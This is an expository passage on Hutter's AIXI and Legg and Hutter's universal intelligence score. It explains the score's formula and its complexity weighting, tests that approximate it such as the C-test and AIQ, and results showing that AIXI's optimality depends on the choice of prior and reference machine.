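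These translations strengthen Hutter's claim. An agent that maximises reward can face the same problems as a predictor, a chess player or a pupil without a special goal for each, provided somebody supplies a suitable reward. But somebody may have to supply the standard of quality, as with creativity. In one of Hutter's function minimisation problems, the agent must find paintings that a particular person likes, and it depends entirely on that person's scores.

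In his overview, Hutter counts memory as built into AIXI because the equation contains the whole history, and he identifies AIXI's knowledge with the short programs that fit that history. He is less sure about association, the ability to group similar observations. Researchers had not settled what makes a grouping correct, so it was unclear what the agent should be rewarded for. He leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware, even in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself.

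## A score for intelligence with AIXI at the top

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal prior, and the same expectation can be used to grade any other policy. Hutter first used it to order agents, counting one as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI comes top because it always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Many other pairs of agents remain unranked because each agent has a higher expected reward than the other after some histories.

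From this ordering Legg and Hutter derived a number, the *universal intelligence score*, which considers only what an agent can expect at the start, before anything has happened. They write it with the Greek letter Υ (upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E.

### The formula, term by term

Most of the formula translates their informal definition of intelligence:

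| Informal definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| An agent | The policy π |
| Ability to achieve goals | V(π, μ), the total reward that π can expect in μ |
| A wide range of environments | The sum over every μ in E |
| (No counterpart) | The weight 2^(−K(μ)) |

The goal has no symbol of its own, because each environment determines what earns reward.

The total reward has to be finite. If the Two Coins Game paid a dollar per win forever, a good player and a mediocre one would both expect an infinite total. Discounting later rewards would solve this, but it limits how far ahead an agent plans, and any limit is too short for some task. Legg and Hutter note that looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Each discount factor would also produce a different score, and they wanted a single definition.

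They therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game qualifies if round k pays 2⁻ᵏ dollars. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 0.5, and always guessing 2 has a value of 0.25. Half of the prize money depends on the first round, so this version favours a player who starts well. The set E also contains versions in which the prizes shrink slowly or begin only in the thousandth round. How much early rewards count compared with late ones is still a choice, but it is now part of each environment, and the score combines all the environments.

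Legg and Hutter wanted E to be as large as possible, because they regard flexibility as a defining feature of intelligence. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. But the set of all conceivable environments is too large. Most of them have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn. E is therefore limited to computable environments. These can still involve chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. A very short program can calculate that each side of a fair coin has a probability of 1/2, even though no program can print a typical endless series of tosses.

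Some people doubt that the real universe is computable, for example because they believe in free will. Legg and Hutter reply that all known laws of physics, including those of quantum theory, are computable in this sense. Even if one were not, they argue, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate in most situations, so an agent that copes with computable environments would probably still do well.

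### Why simple environments count for more

The weights of infinitely many environments can have a finite sum only if some environments count for more than others. Legg and Hutter follow Solomonoff in halving an environment's weight for each additional bit of its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ). The weights add up to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

The informal definition does not mention simplicity, so this weighting needs its own justification. Legg and Hutter argue from the position of an agent that has seen only part of its environment. Many hypotheses fit what it has seen, and it needs some other reason to prefer one. Intelligence tests treat a preference for simplicity as correct. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The formula

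2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. A score that gives simple environments more weight will, on average, reward agents that reason in this way.

The score weights environments by complexity, although difficulty may seem a more natural choice. Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment can be easy. For example, an environment could have a rich set of relationships between actions and observations but always give the maximum reward. Describing it takes a long program, and an agent may never learn to predict it, but every policy is perfect, including doing nothing. An environment is difficult if even the simplest good policy for it is complex. Go is a simple environment because its rules are short, but it is difficult to play well.

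Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, with simpler ones counting more, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, not to policies. A heavily weighted environment is therefore not necessarily easy. Environments that give every agent the maximum reward raise all scores by the same amount, so a score well above zero is not in itself a sign of intelligence.

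### The ten-dollar notes

Because the score is an expectation over many environments, a lucky result in one barely affects it. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference between intelligence and luck with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says "yes" and pockets it if the player says "no". A sensible player might try both answers a few times, but will have settled on "yes" by the 13th round. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

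"Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A program for the deadly game needs extra code to treat round 13 differently, so it is longer than a program in which "yes" always pays, and has less weight. If only the money counts, saying "no" in round 13 costs $10 in the harmless game, while being shot costs the $70 from the last seven notes. "Yes" is therefore better unless the deadly program has at least a seventh of the harmless one's weight, and three extra bits are enough to reduce it to an eighth. Valuing the player's life at more than $70 doesn't make "no" safer, because a program in which "no" is fatal in round 13 is about equally short, and nothing in the first twelve rounds favours one deadly program over the other.

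### The No Free Lunch theorem

The weights are not uniform, which also answers critics, such as Bruce Edmonds, who cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem against universal intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

Suppose an environment shows two binary digits and rewards a correct guess of the third. Under a uniform average, all eight series of three digits are equally likely, so the third digit is 0 half the time, whatever the first two were. Every method of guessing then does equally well, including betting against any pattern. Now suppose each extra bit needed to describe a series halves its probability. If 000 takes 4 bits to describe and 001 takes 6, then after two zeros another 0 is four times as probable as a 1, and a player who continues the pattern is right 80%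 of the time.

Legg and Hutter accept that a different theorem of this kind might limit how high any computable agent can score, though they knew of none. They add that if feasible machines had such a limit and people scored above it, this would prove that human thought involves something no computer can do. The answer to Edmonds is sound, but it makes the score depend on program lengths and therefore on the reference machine. An unusual choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

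### A specialist and a generalist

An example with only three environments, which take 3, 4 and 10 bits to describe, shows how strong the weighting is:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | **0.020** | **0.113** |

The two agents would score 0.40 and 0.43 with equal weights, but with complexity weights the generalist scores almost six times as much as the specialist. The specialist's perfect performance in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to its score. The specialist would gain as much by raising its value in the 3-bit environment from 0.1 to 0.108.

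Mastering a single complex subject adds almost nothing to an agent's score, however much people value that subject. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹. Complex environments still matter as a group, because there are so many of them and an agent that can learn one can usually learn others.

### Ranking simple agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter therefore check their definition by comparing simple agents whose ranking by intelligence seems clear.

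An agent that acts at random has about the lowest score of any agent that is not trying to fail. It gets some reward, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue, a specialist, has a very high value in the environment that describes chess, but that environment has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue has a low value elsewhere.

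Legg and Hutter's "basic" agent learns a little by keeping a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. In 90% of cycles it takes the action with the best average for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. They rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue because many environments have some structure it can use. The ranking follows from defining intelligence as performance across a wide range of environments, though many people would hesitate to call such a crude program more intelligent than Deep Blue.

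The basic agent fails in an environment where it can choose "up" or "down" and earns a reward only if its action differs from the previous one. The reward in cycle k is 2⁻ᵏ. The best policy is to alternate, but the agent's table records only one average reward for each action, and neither action is good in itself. Once the agent has earned a reward by switching to "down", it will mostly repeat "down" and get nothing. A random agent switches half the time and would probably do better. Legg and Hutter say that the basic agent does better than the random one in almost all environments, but they do not prove it. An improved agent, which bases its table on the last two actions, observations and rewards, can learn to alternate.

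That agent still considers only the next reward, which is a disadvantage on a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, for no reward. If it has climbed, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and earns 2⁻ᵏ. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total. One that climbs at every opportunity collects

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3,

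more than five times as much. Both agents with tables almost always rest, and climb only when a random action happens to take them up the ladder. Legg and Hutter add an agent that maximises the sum of the next two estimated rewards. It learns to climb, so it ranks higher again. But if the ladder took two cycles to climb, this agent would also stay at the bottom.

Agents that remember more and plan further ahead come next in the series, although Legg and Hutter admit that it soon becomes hard to prove which of two agents scores higher. AIXI has the highest score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the score uses. This result follows from how Hutter constructed the ordering behind the score, so it is not an independent discovery about AIXI. The lower ranks are better evidence for the definition, because the formula could have ranked those agents in an order that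 contradicts common sense.

Legg and Hutter were unsure how high people would score. A person should be able to exploit the structure of very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether people might score lower than some machine-learning algorithms, and said that only experiments could settle it.

### From the definition to a test

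Legg and Hutter prefer to define intelligence in the strongest form, even though nobody can compute it, and then look for tests that approximate it. They compare this to defining a random sequence as one with no regularity at all. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians use a limited set of tests. If those tests were the definition, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random.

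One such test, the C-test, was published by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado in 1998, before the definition. Test-takers continue series of letters, as in ordinary IQ tests, but each series in the C-test has a calculated complexity. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the next letter is d) has complexity 14. To make the calculation possible, the designers replaced Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. Even so, Legg and Veness report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

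The designers also made sure that one explanation of each series was much simpler than any other, which gives every question a clear answer and makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. People who took the test got plausible results, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. But the C-test measures only prediction, and a machine may be able to do well on it with narrow tricks. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly simple program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100 on various IQ tests.

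*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) presents a test that uses interactive environments and adapts the complexity of the tasks to the examinee. The examiner can stop the test at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The environments must react immediately and be balanced, so that a random agent's expected reward is zero. The test also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's measure does.

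### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates environments by choosing the bits of a program at random. A particular 3-bit program then turns up in one of every 8 draws on average, and a particular 10-bit program in one of every 1,024. A plain average of an agent's results therefore gives each environment the right weight without anyone having to calculate its complexity. The drawback is that the examiner knows the length of only one program for each environment, which may not be the shortest.

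They wrote the programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's action and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Since some programs never finish, the test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. About 90% stay within the limit. Each run has a fixed number of cycles, all weighted equally, because discounting would give the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned most.

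The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. Any agent that ignores its rewards, whether it acts at random or follows a sophisticated strategy, therefore scores zero on AIQ, because its gains in one version of an environment cancel its losses in the other.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order, from lowest to highest:

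1. an agent that acts at random
2. one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations
3. three versions of *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action brings in each situation
4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI.

In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it simulated more possible futures before each action. Letting it use a larger model of the world helped only up to a point, although the margins of error were too wide to be certain.

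Almost 40% of the sampled environments were programs of ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had more than 20, so complex environments matter collectively. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, and many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

The agents kept roughly the same order when Legg and Veness changed details of the language, such as the number of different symbols. But they tried only one language and acknowledged that others could give different results. They also compared only algorithms from one family, whose order they already expected. The experiment supports the claim that a test can approximate the definition, but it gives no evidence of how people or very different machines would score.

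### People and Q-learning take the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) simplified Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test and gave it to the Q-learning algorithm and to 20 students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

Each exercise takes place in a space of three to nine cells, with one-way connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeat the same series of moves through the space, though they may start in different cells. Good leaves positive rewards where it goes and Evil leaves negative ones. The rewards vanish after one step, so a player has to be in the same cell as Good to earn anything. Players can see all the cells and characters, but nobody tells them which character is Good, or that the characters matter. Human players saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and learned their rewards from green and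 red arrows. The seven exercises took 20 to 80 steps each, 350 in total, or roughly 20 minutes.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step (from −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

A random player's expected score is zero. The small difference between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, and this relationship was stronger for Q-learning.

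Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered Q-learning not very intelligent, so they inferred that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on knowing beforehand which of the two is more intelligent. Anyone who defines intelligence as the score has to find the fault in how the test approximates that score.

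There are many such faults. The researchers had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 sessions on similar environments, while the people had no practice. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), reports that most participants did not understand how the exercises worked until halfway through the test, and that the colours distracted them. Much of the test therefore measured how quickly people worked out what the task was, a problem that animal researchers also have.

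The test was also too short to show what either side could learn. In one eight-cell environment from the thesis, a simple rule that follows Good and avoids Evil earned almost 0.5 per step over 10,000 steps, and Q-learning eventually reached about 0.63. Both are far above the averages in the comparison with people.

Legg and Veness object that the environments differed too much from those in the definition. The environments did not come from a general-purpose programming language, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. They also suspect that the simple random patterns suited an algorithm better than a person. The result is therefore weak evidence against the universal intelligence score.

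Insa-Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless suspected that the deeper problem was the universal distribution, which the score does use. They argue that it favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in complex environments. Insa-Cabrera thinks there is practically no chance of generating an environment that requires higher mental abilities. Randomly generated programs give people little opportunity to use advantages such as cooperating with one another and reusing what they learned in earlier problems. He notes that social behaviour took millions of years to evolve, so nobody should expect it to appear in a short random program. As a remedy, he discusses a proposal to place the agents under test in each other's environments.

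A defender of the score could answer that simple programs can produce rich worlds if they run for long enough. Legg and Veness found little support for this, since raising the limit on computation in AIQ made no measurable difference. But any limit they could test was tiny compared with what a realistic world would need. The defender could also accept the result. If people have only a modest ability to cope with arbitrary computable environments, as Legg and Hutter thought possible, then a low human score is accurate.

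Giving more weight to language, society and accumulated knowledge would probably put people well ahead of Q-learning. But somebody would then have to decide which abilities count, which is the problem Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. The experiment therefore makes it harder to argue that Υ is both neutral between kinds of agent and a measure of what people ordinarily call intelligence.

### Recent uses

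Researchers still design tests from the same mathematics. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues evaluate leading AI models on increasingly complex problems that require compressing information and predicting how it continues. They present the test as independent of human questions and expected answers. Its emphasis on prediction and compression makes it closer to the C-test than to AIQ.

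In June 2026, the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues used a scale with AIXI at the top to discuss how AI might develop after reaching human level. On their continuum of machine intelligence, artificial superintelligence lies between human-level AGI and Universal AI. They informally describe superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. Because Universal AI, the endpoint of the continuum, is well understood, "more intelligent than people" has a meaning even where no human is available for comparison.

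To estimate how fast AI is moving along this continuum, Genewein and colleagues use measurable quantities such as benchmark results and *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. They leave open how this translates into intelligence. Progress will be steady if each new ability requires a fixed multiple of the previous compute, but exponential if abilities grow in proportion to compute.

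## What it means to call AIXI optimal

Hutter described AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score, but this is weak support for his claim because the score and the agent use the same weights. A sense of "optimal" in which AIXI beats other agents under any choice of weights would support it better.

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, Leike examined eight candidate definitions of optimality. Two of them are too strict. No agent can earn the maximum reward at every step in every environment, because some environments never give it. An agent also cannot follow the best policy for its environment from the first step unless it already knows the environment. In the two-button example, the best first press is L if program A is correct and R if program B is correct, but the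 agent has to press a button before it can tell which program is correct.

### Best on average

AIXI has the highest expected reward when rewards are averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and add that it does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment.

AIXI is optimal in this sense by construction, and the same construction works with any other weights. An agent that starts out nearly certain that pressing L will end the world, and plans perfectly on that basis, has the highest average reward under its own prior. This kind of optimality therefore supports calling AIXI "most intelligent" only for people who already accept the universal prior on a particular reference machine, and it does not support calling AIXI "unbiased" at all.

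### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, a definition that does not involve weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that beat AIXI in this way would also have a higher weighted average, but no policy has a higher average than AIXI.

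However, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins twice as often as a player who always guesses 2. But another computable environment gives the maximum reward forever to anyone whose first guess is 2, and nothing to anyone else. Always guessing 1 does worse there, so it does not match or beat always guessing 2 in every environment.

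The general proof constructs such an environment for any policy and any supposedly better rival. The environment reproduces a history after which the two policies act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the first policy would, and 0 forever otherwise. It only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policies are not. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because, for every rival, there is one in which the policy does better.

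Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior because it ignores how probable each environment is. For the same reason, a policy needs to do better than a rival in only one environment, however contrived, to avoid being dominated by it. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from an agent that does nothing.

### Doing well in the end

A more useful requirement is that an agent should eventually do as well as any agent could, even if it loses reward while it learns. A policy is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if its value approaches the best achievable value in each of them, whatever has happened so far. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is AIXI, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) summarise in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

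Leike points out that the guarantee requires a prior over that class alone. One suitable class consists of environments with finitely many situations, none of which the agent can leave for good. The agent's horizon also has to keep growing. Exploring such an environment thoroughly takes roughly a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of the horizon as it grows. The agent could therefore forget everything, explore again and still lose almost nothing.

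This is the best result in AIXI's favour, because it holds for any positive weights on the environments in the class. But it does not apply to AIXI with the full universal prior, because some computable environments contain irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one environment, pressing L first leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and pressing R first leads to 0. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. Whichever button an agent presses first, it gets 0 at every later step in one of the two environments, whatever it learns afterwards, so no policy is self-optimising in a class that contains both.

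### Why AIXI stops exploring

*Asymptotic optimality* is a weaker requirement. The agent's value only has to approach the best value still achievable after its own past actions, so an agent can satisfy it even after making an irreversible mistake. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish a strong version, in which the difference from the best achievable value must shrink to zero, from a weak version, in which only the average of that difference over time must. The weak version allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

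Hutter conjectured that AIXI satisfies the weak version in all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it does not, and that no other choice of fixed prior would help. Leike's version of the proof can be restated with two buttons, L and R. Pressing L always gives a reward of 1/2. Pressing R starts a long detour with no reward, which returns the agent to the start. The detours get longer, so that each one takes up nearly all of the agent's horizon.

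If AIXI kept taking these detours forever, its predictions about the results of its own behaviour would become accurate, and it would come to expect almost no reward from them. But AIXI never eliminates the true environment, in which pressing L gives a reward of 1/2. If that environment has a weight of 1/8, AIXI's expected reward for pressing L is at least 1/16, whatever happens in the other environments. Its expected reward for a detour eventually falls below 1/16, and from then on AIXI only presses L.

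A second environment behaves exactly like the first until AIXI has given up on R. After that, the detour leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI keeps earning 1/2 and never discovers the change, because its history is the same in both environments. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Giving up on R may be reasonable, because a program in which the detour suddenly becomes profitable is longer than one in which it stays useless, and checking means forgoing reward. Other agents have similar difficulties. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with computable discounting can satisfy the strong version in all computable environments. Such an agent would eventually have to stop exploring for long periods, and the environment could change afterwards.

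They also proved that whether any agent can satisfy the weak version depends on how it discounts future rewards. It is possible with a constant discount factor, such as 0.95. It can be impossible if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because each thorough exploration then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far. Hutter considered such a horizon for AIXI. The positive result also no longer holds if discounting is replaced with Legg and Hutter's rule that the total reward never exceeds 1.

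### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's example, AIXI explores for a while before it stops. Leike and Hutter showed that on some reference machines it may never explore at all. They begin with any computable policy, however poor, and construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it:

1. Take an ordinary universal prior ξ.
2. Add a punishing environment. It behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates.
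3. Give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply the weights in ξ by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

The new prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and ξ give every percept the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε whatever AIXI observes.

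If AIXI deviates from the policy, it expects no reward from the punishing environment and at most 1 from the others, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). Following the policy is worth its expected reward under ξ. AIXI follows the policy as long as this amount is greater than ε, so it deviates only if the policy's expected reward is small.

Suppose ε is 0.1, the game is the Two Coins Game with fair coins, and the chosen policy is always to guess 2. If a win counts as 1, this policy earns 0.25 per round on average. AIXI sees how the coins fall, so it learns that exactly one head comes up half the time. But it also gives a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, to the hypothesis that any guess other than 2 will end all rewards, so guessing 1 is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Since only a different guess could show AIXI that there is no punishment, it guesses 2 forever and earns half of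 what it could.

Leike and Hutter also show that when AIXI is choosing among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it at any machine that pays something. In a prediction task, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that considers only the next reward does not have this problem in prediction, because whenever it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, it has nothing to lose by choosing another.

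The construction also affects the intelligence score. The chosen policy can be close to the worst possible one, so an AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the reference machine used for the score. If almost all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

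A second construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two buttons. Every program on the prior's reference machine starts with m extra bits, one for each step, which determine whether the program swaps the two buttons at that step. All patterns of swaps are equally probable, so every policy has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

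### A constant that matters only in action

Changing the reference machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. Theorists often treat this constant as unimportant because it has little effect on prediction. By Solomonoff's bound, c extra bits add at most about 0.35c to the total squared error over an infinite sequence.

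The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 divides all the ordinary weights by 20, which is equivalent to making every program a little over 4 bits longer. This adds at most about 1.5 to a predictor's total squared error, so the predictor is almost as good as before, but an agent with the same prior can lose half its reward forever.

The difference arises because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. If its prior favours a wrong hypothesis, it makes mistakes and learns from them. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that an action is disastrous, it avoids the action and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief.

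The intelligence score is sensitive to the reference machine for a simpler reason. Changing the machine can change an environment's complexity by c bits, which multiplies or divides its weight by 2ᶜ, and no later evidence corrects for this. In the earlier example, the specialist earns 0.1 in two environments and 1 in the third, while the generalist earns 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so which of them scores higher depends on the weights the machine gives the three environments.

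| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the three environments | 3, 4 and 10 bits | 6, 7 and 2 bits |
| Specialist's score | 0.020 | **0.252** |
| Generalist's score | **0.113** | 0.039 |

The second machine could be a programming language with a very short command for the environment in which the specialist excels. The ranking reverses even though no length changes by more than 8 bits. Changes of at most 4 bits are enough to reverse it. With lengths of 7, 8 and 6 bits, the specialist wins by about 0.017 to 0.009. If no length changed by more than 3 bits, the generalist would stay ahead. This margin is small, because a program that translates one ordinary programming language into another is usually far longer than 4 bits.

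### Looking for a natural reference machine

Leike and Hutter's results show that a universal prior can still be terrible, but not that AIXI would behave badly if its programs were written in, say, Python. Nobody would choose a dogmatic machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. One reply is therefore to restrict AIXI to natural reference machines.

It is hard to say which machines are natural. Hutter suggested requiring short translations between the agent's machine and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The test might also let some dogmatic priors through, because both translations can be short. One direction takes only about −log₂ ε bits. The other has to describe the chosen policy, but a policy such as doing nothing takes very few bits to describe.

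In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard universal machine. He considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, given the length of the translation, and looked for a stable distribution over all machines. Machines with a high probability in that distribution would have counted as natural, but he found that no such distribution exists.

The choice between two reasonable languages can also matter. In the example with two buttons, an agent with 100 presses tries R if program B is 1 bit longer than program A, but never tries it if B is 10 bits longer. Two languages could differ in this way even if nobody designed either to mislead the agent. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory.

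### Making the agent explore

Another approach is to change the agent by adding phases of exploration to AIXI, as Tor Lattimore did in 2013 with *BayesExp*. Whenever BayesExp expects to learn more than a threshold amount about its environment, it spends a whole horizon gathering information. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. BayesExp is asymptotically optimal in the weak sense if its horizon grows slowly enough.

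In *Thompson sampling*, an older method, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a whole horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior in the coin game, the ordinary environments keep 1/11 of the weight, so the agent picks one of them about once in 11 times. When it does, it will probably guess 1, and when no punishment follows, it can rule out the punishing environment. Leike proved that the expected difference between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment with positive prior weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors.

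*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent whose value approaches the best achievable value with probability 1 in all computable environments, provided the agent has a bounded horizon. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, which covers only agents that never act at random.

These guarantees do not depend on the prior, but they apply only in the limit, so an agent can waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy them. Exploration can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Leike describes a row of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the first pays 0.99 and there are 100 others. Over 100 rounds, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first machine and loses 1 in total compared with the best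 possible result. Thompson sampling looks for the best machine and loses about 50.

Exploration can lead to irreversible mistakes. A part of the environment that looks like a trap might contain a large reward, and an asymptotically optimal agent eventually has to explore it to find out. Leike concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to Toby Ord. BayesExp will even take actions to which it assigns a high probability of disaster. AIXI's limited exploration looks more reasonable by comparison.

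If the environment always allows recovery, this conflict disappears. Leike proved that under this assumption, and some conditions on discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero. But then the guarantee no longer covers all computable environments.

### More data, or a relative standard

Genewein and colleagues suggest that data may remedy a poor reference machine. One could collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and use it to train a practical approximation to a universal predictor or agent. This should work well if the data contain evidence about actions the agent would otherwise avoid. For example, a trainer could make the dogmatic agent guess 1 a few times, and the lack of punishment would rule out the punishing environment.

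However, one can construct another dogmatic prior in which punishment begins only after training. It makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior throughout training, so no amount of training data can weaken it. A participant in the online discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* also doubted that an agent could unlearn such a prior during training. On an ordinary machine, a program with delayed punishment starts with little weight, for the same reason as the deadly version of the game with the ten-dollar notes. Data can therefore improve a reasonable prior but cannot correct every bad one. An agent trained on data about our world would also be biased towards that world, which its designers probably want but which is not what Hutter meant by unbiased.

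Leike and Hutter accept that intelligence, as AIXI defines it, is relative to a prior. They write that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but that no remaining optimality result is both objective and nontrivial. On this reading, Hutter can call AIXI the most intelligent agent only by the score that uses its own reference machine, and unbiased only in the sense that its prior does not rule out any computable environment. A comparison between two agents is more convincing if it holds for many reference machines, as it would if one agent did better in nearly every environment.

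Leike ended his analysis by asking what would make a good optimality criterion for general agents. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter still described objective guarantees as difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in a wide range of environments.

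## Unlimited computation and what can be approximated

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter deliberately assumed unlimited computing power to distinguish problems that are hard only for lack of computing power from those that are hard because nobody has stated them precisely.

The rules of chess fix the starting position, the legal moves and the result of every finished game. With unlimited computing power, a short program could therefore play perfectly by going through all possible games and working backwards from the results to the best move. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ games, so no real computer could finish this search.

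Driving a car is different because a programmer would first have to specify everything pedestrians, other drivers and wet roads might do, how probable each possibility is, and what counts as driving well. Even an infinitely fast computer could not fill in anything the programmer left out. Hutter concludes that the problem of AI had not yet been well defined, and offers AIXI as a definition. For driving, AIXI supplies the possible worlds and their probabilities, but someone still has to express good driving as a reward.

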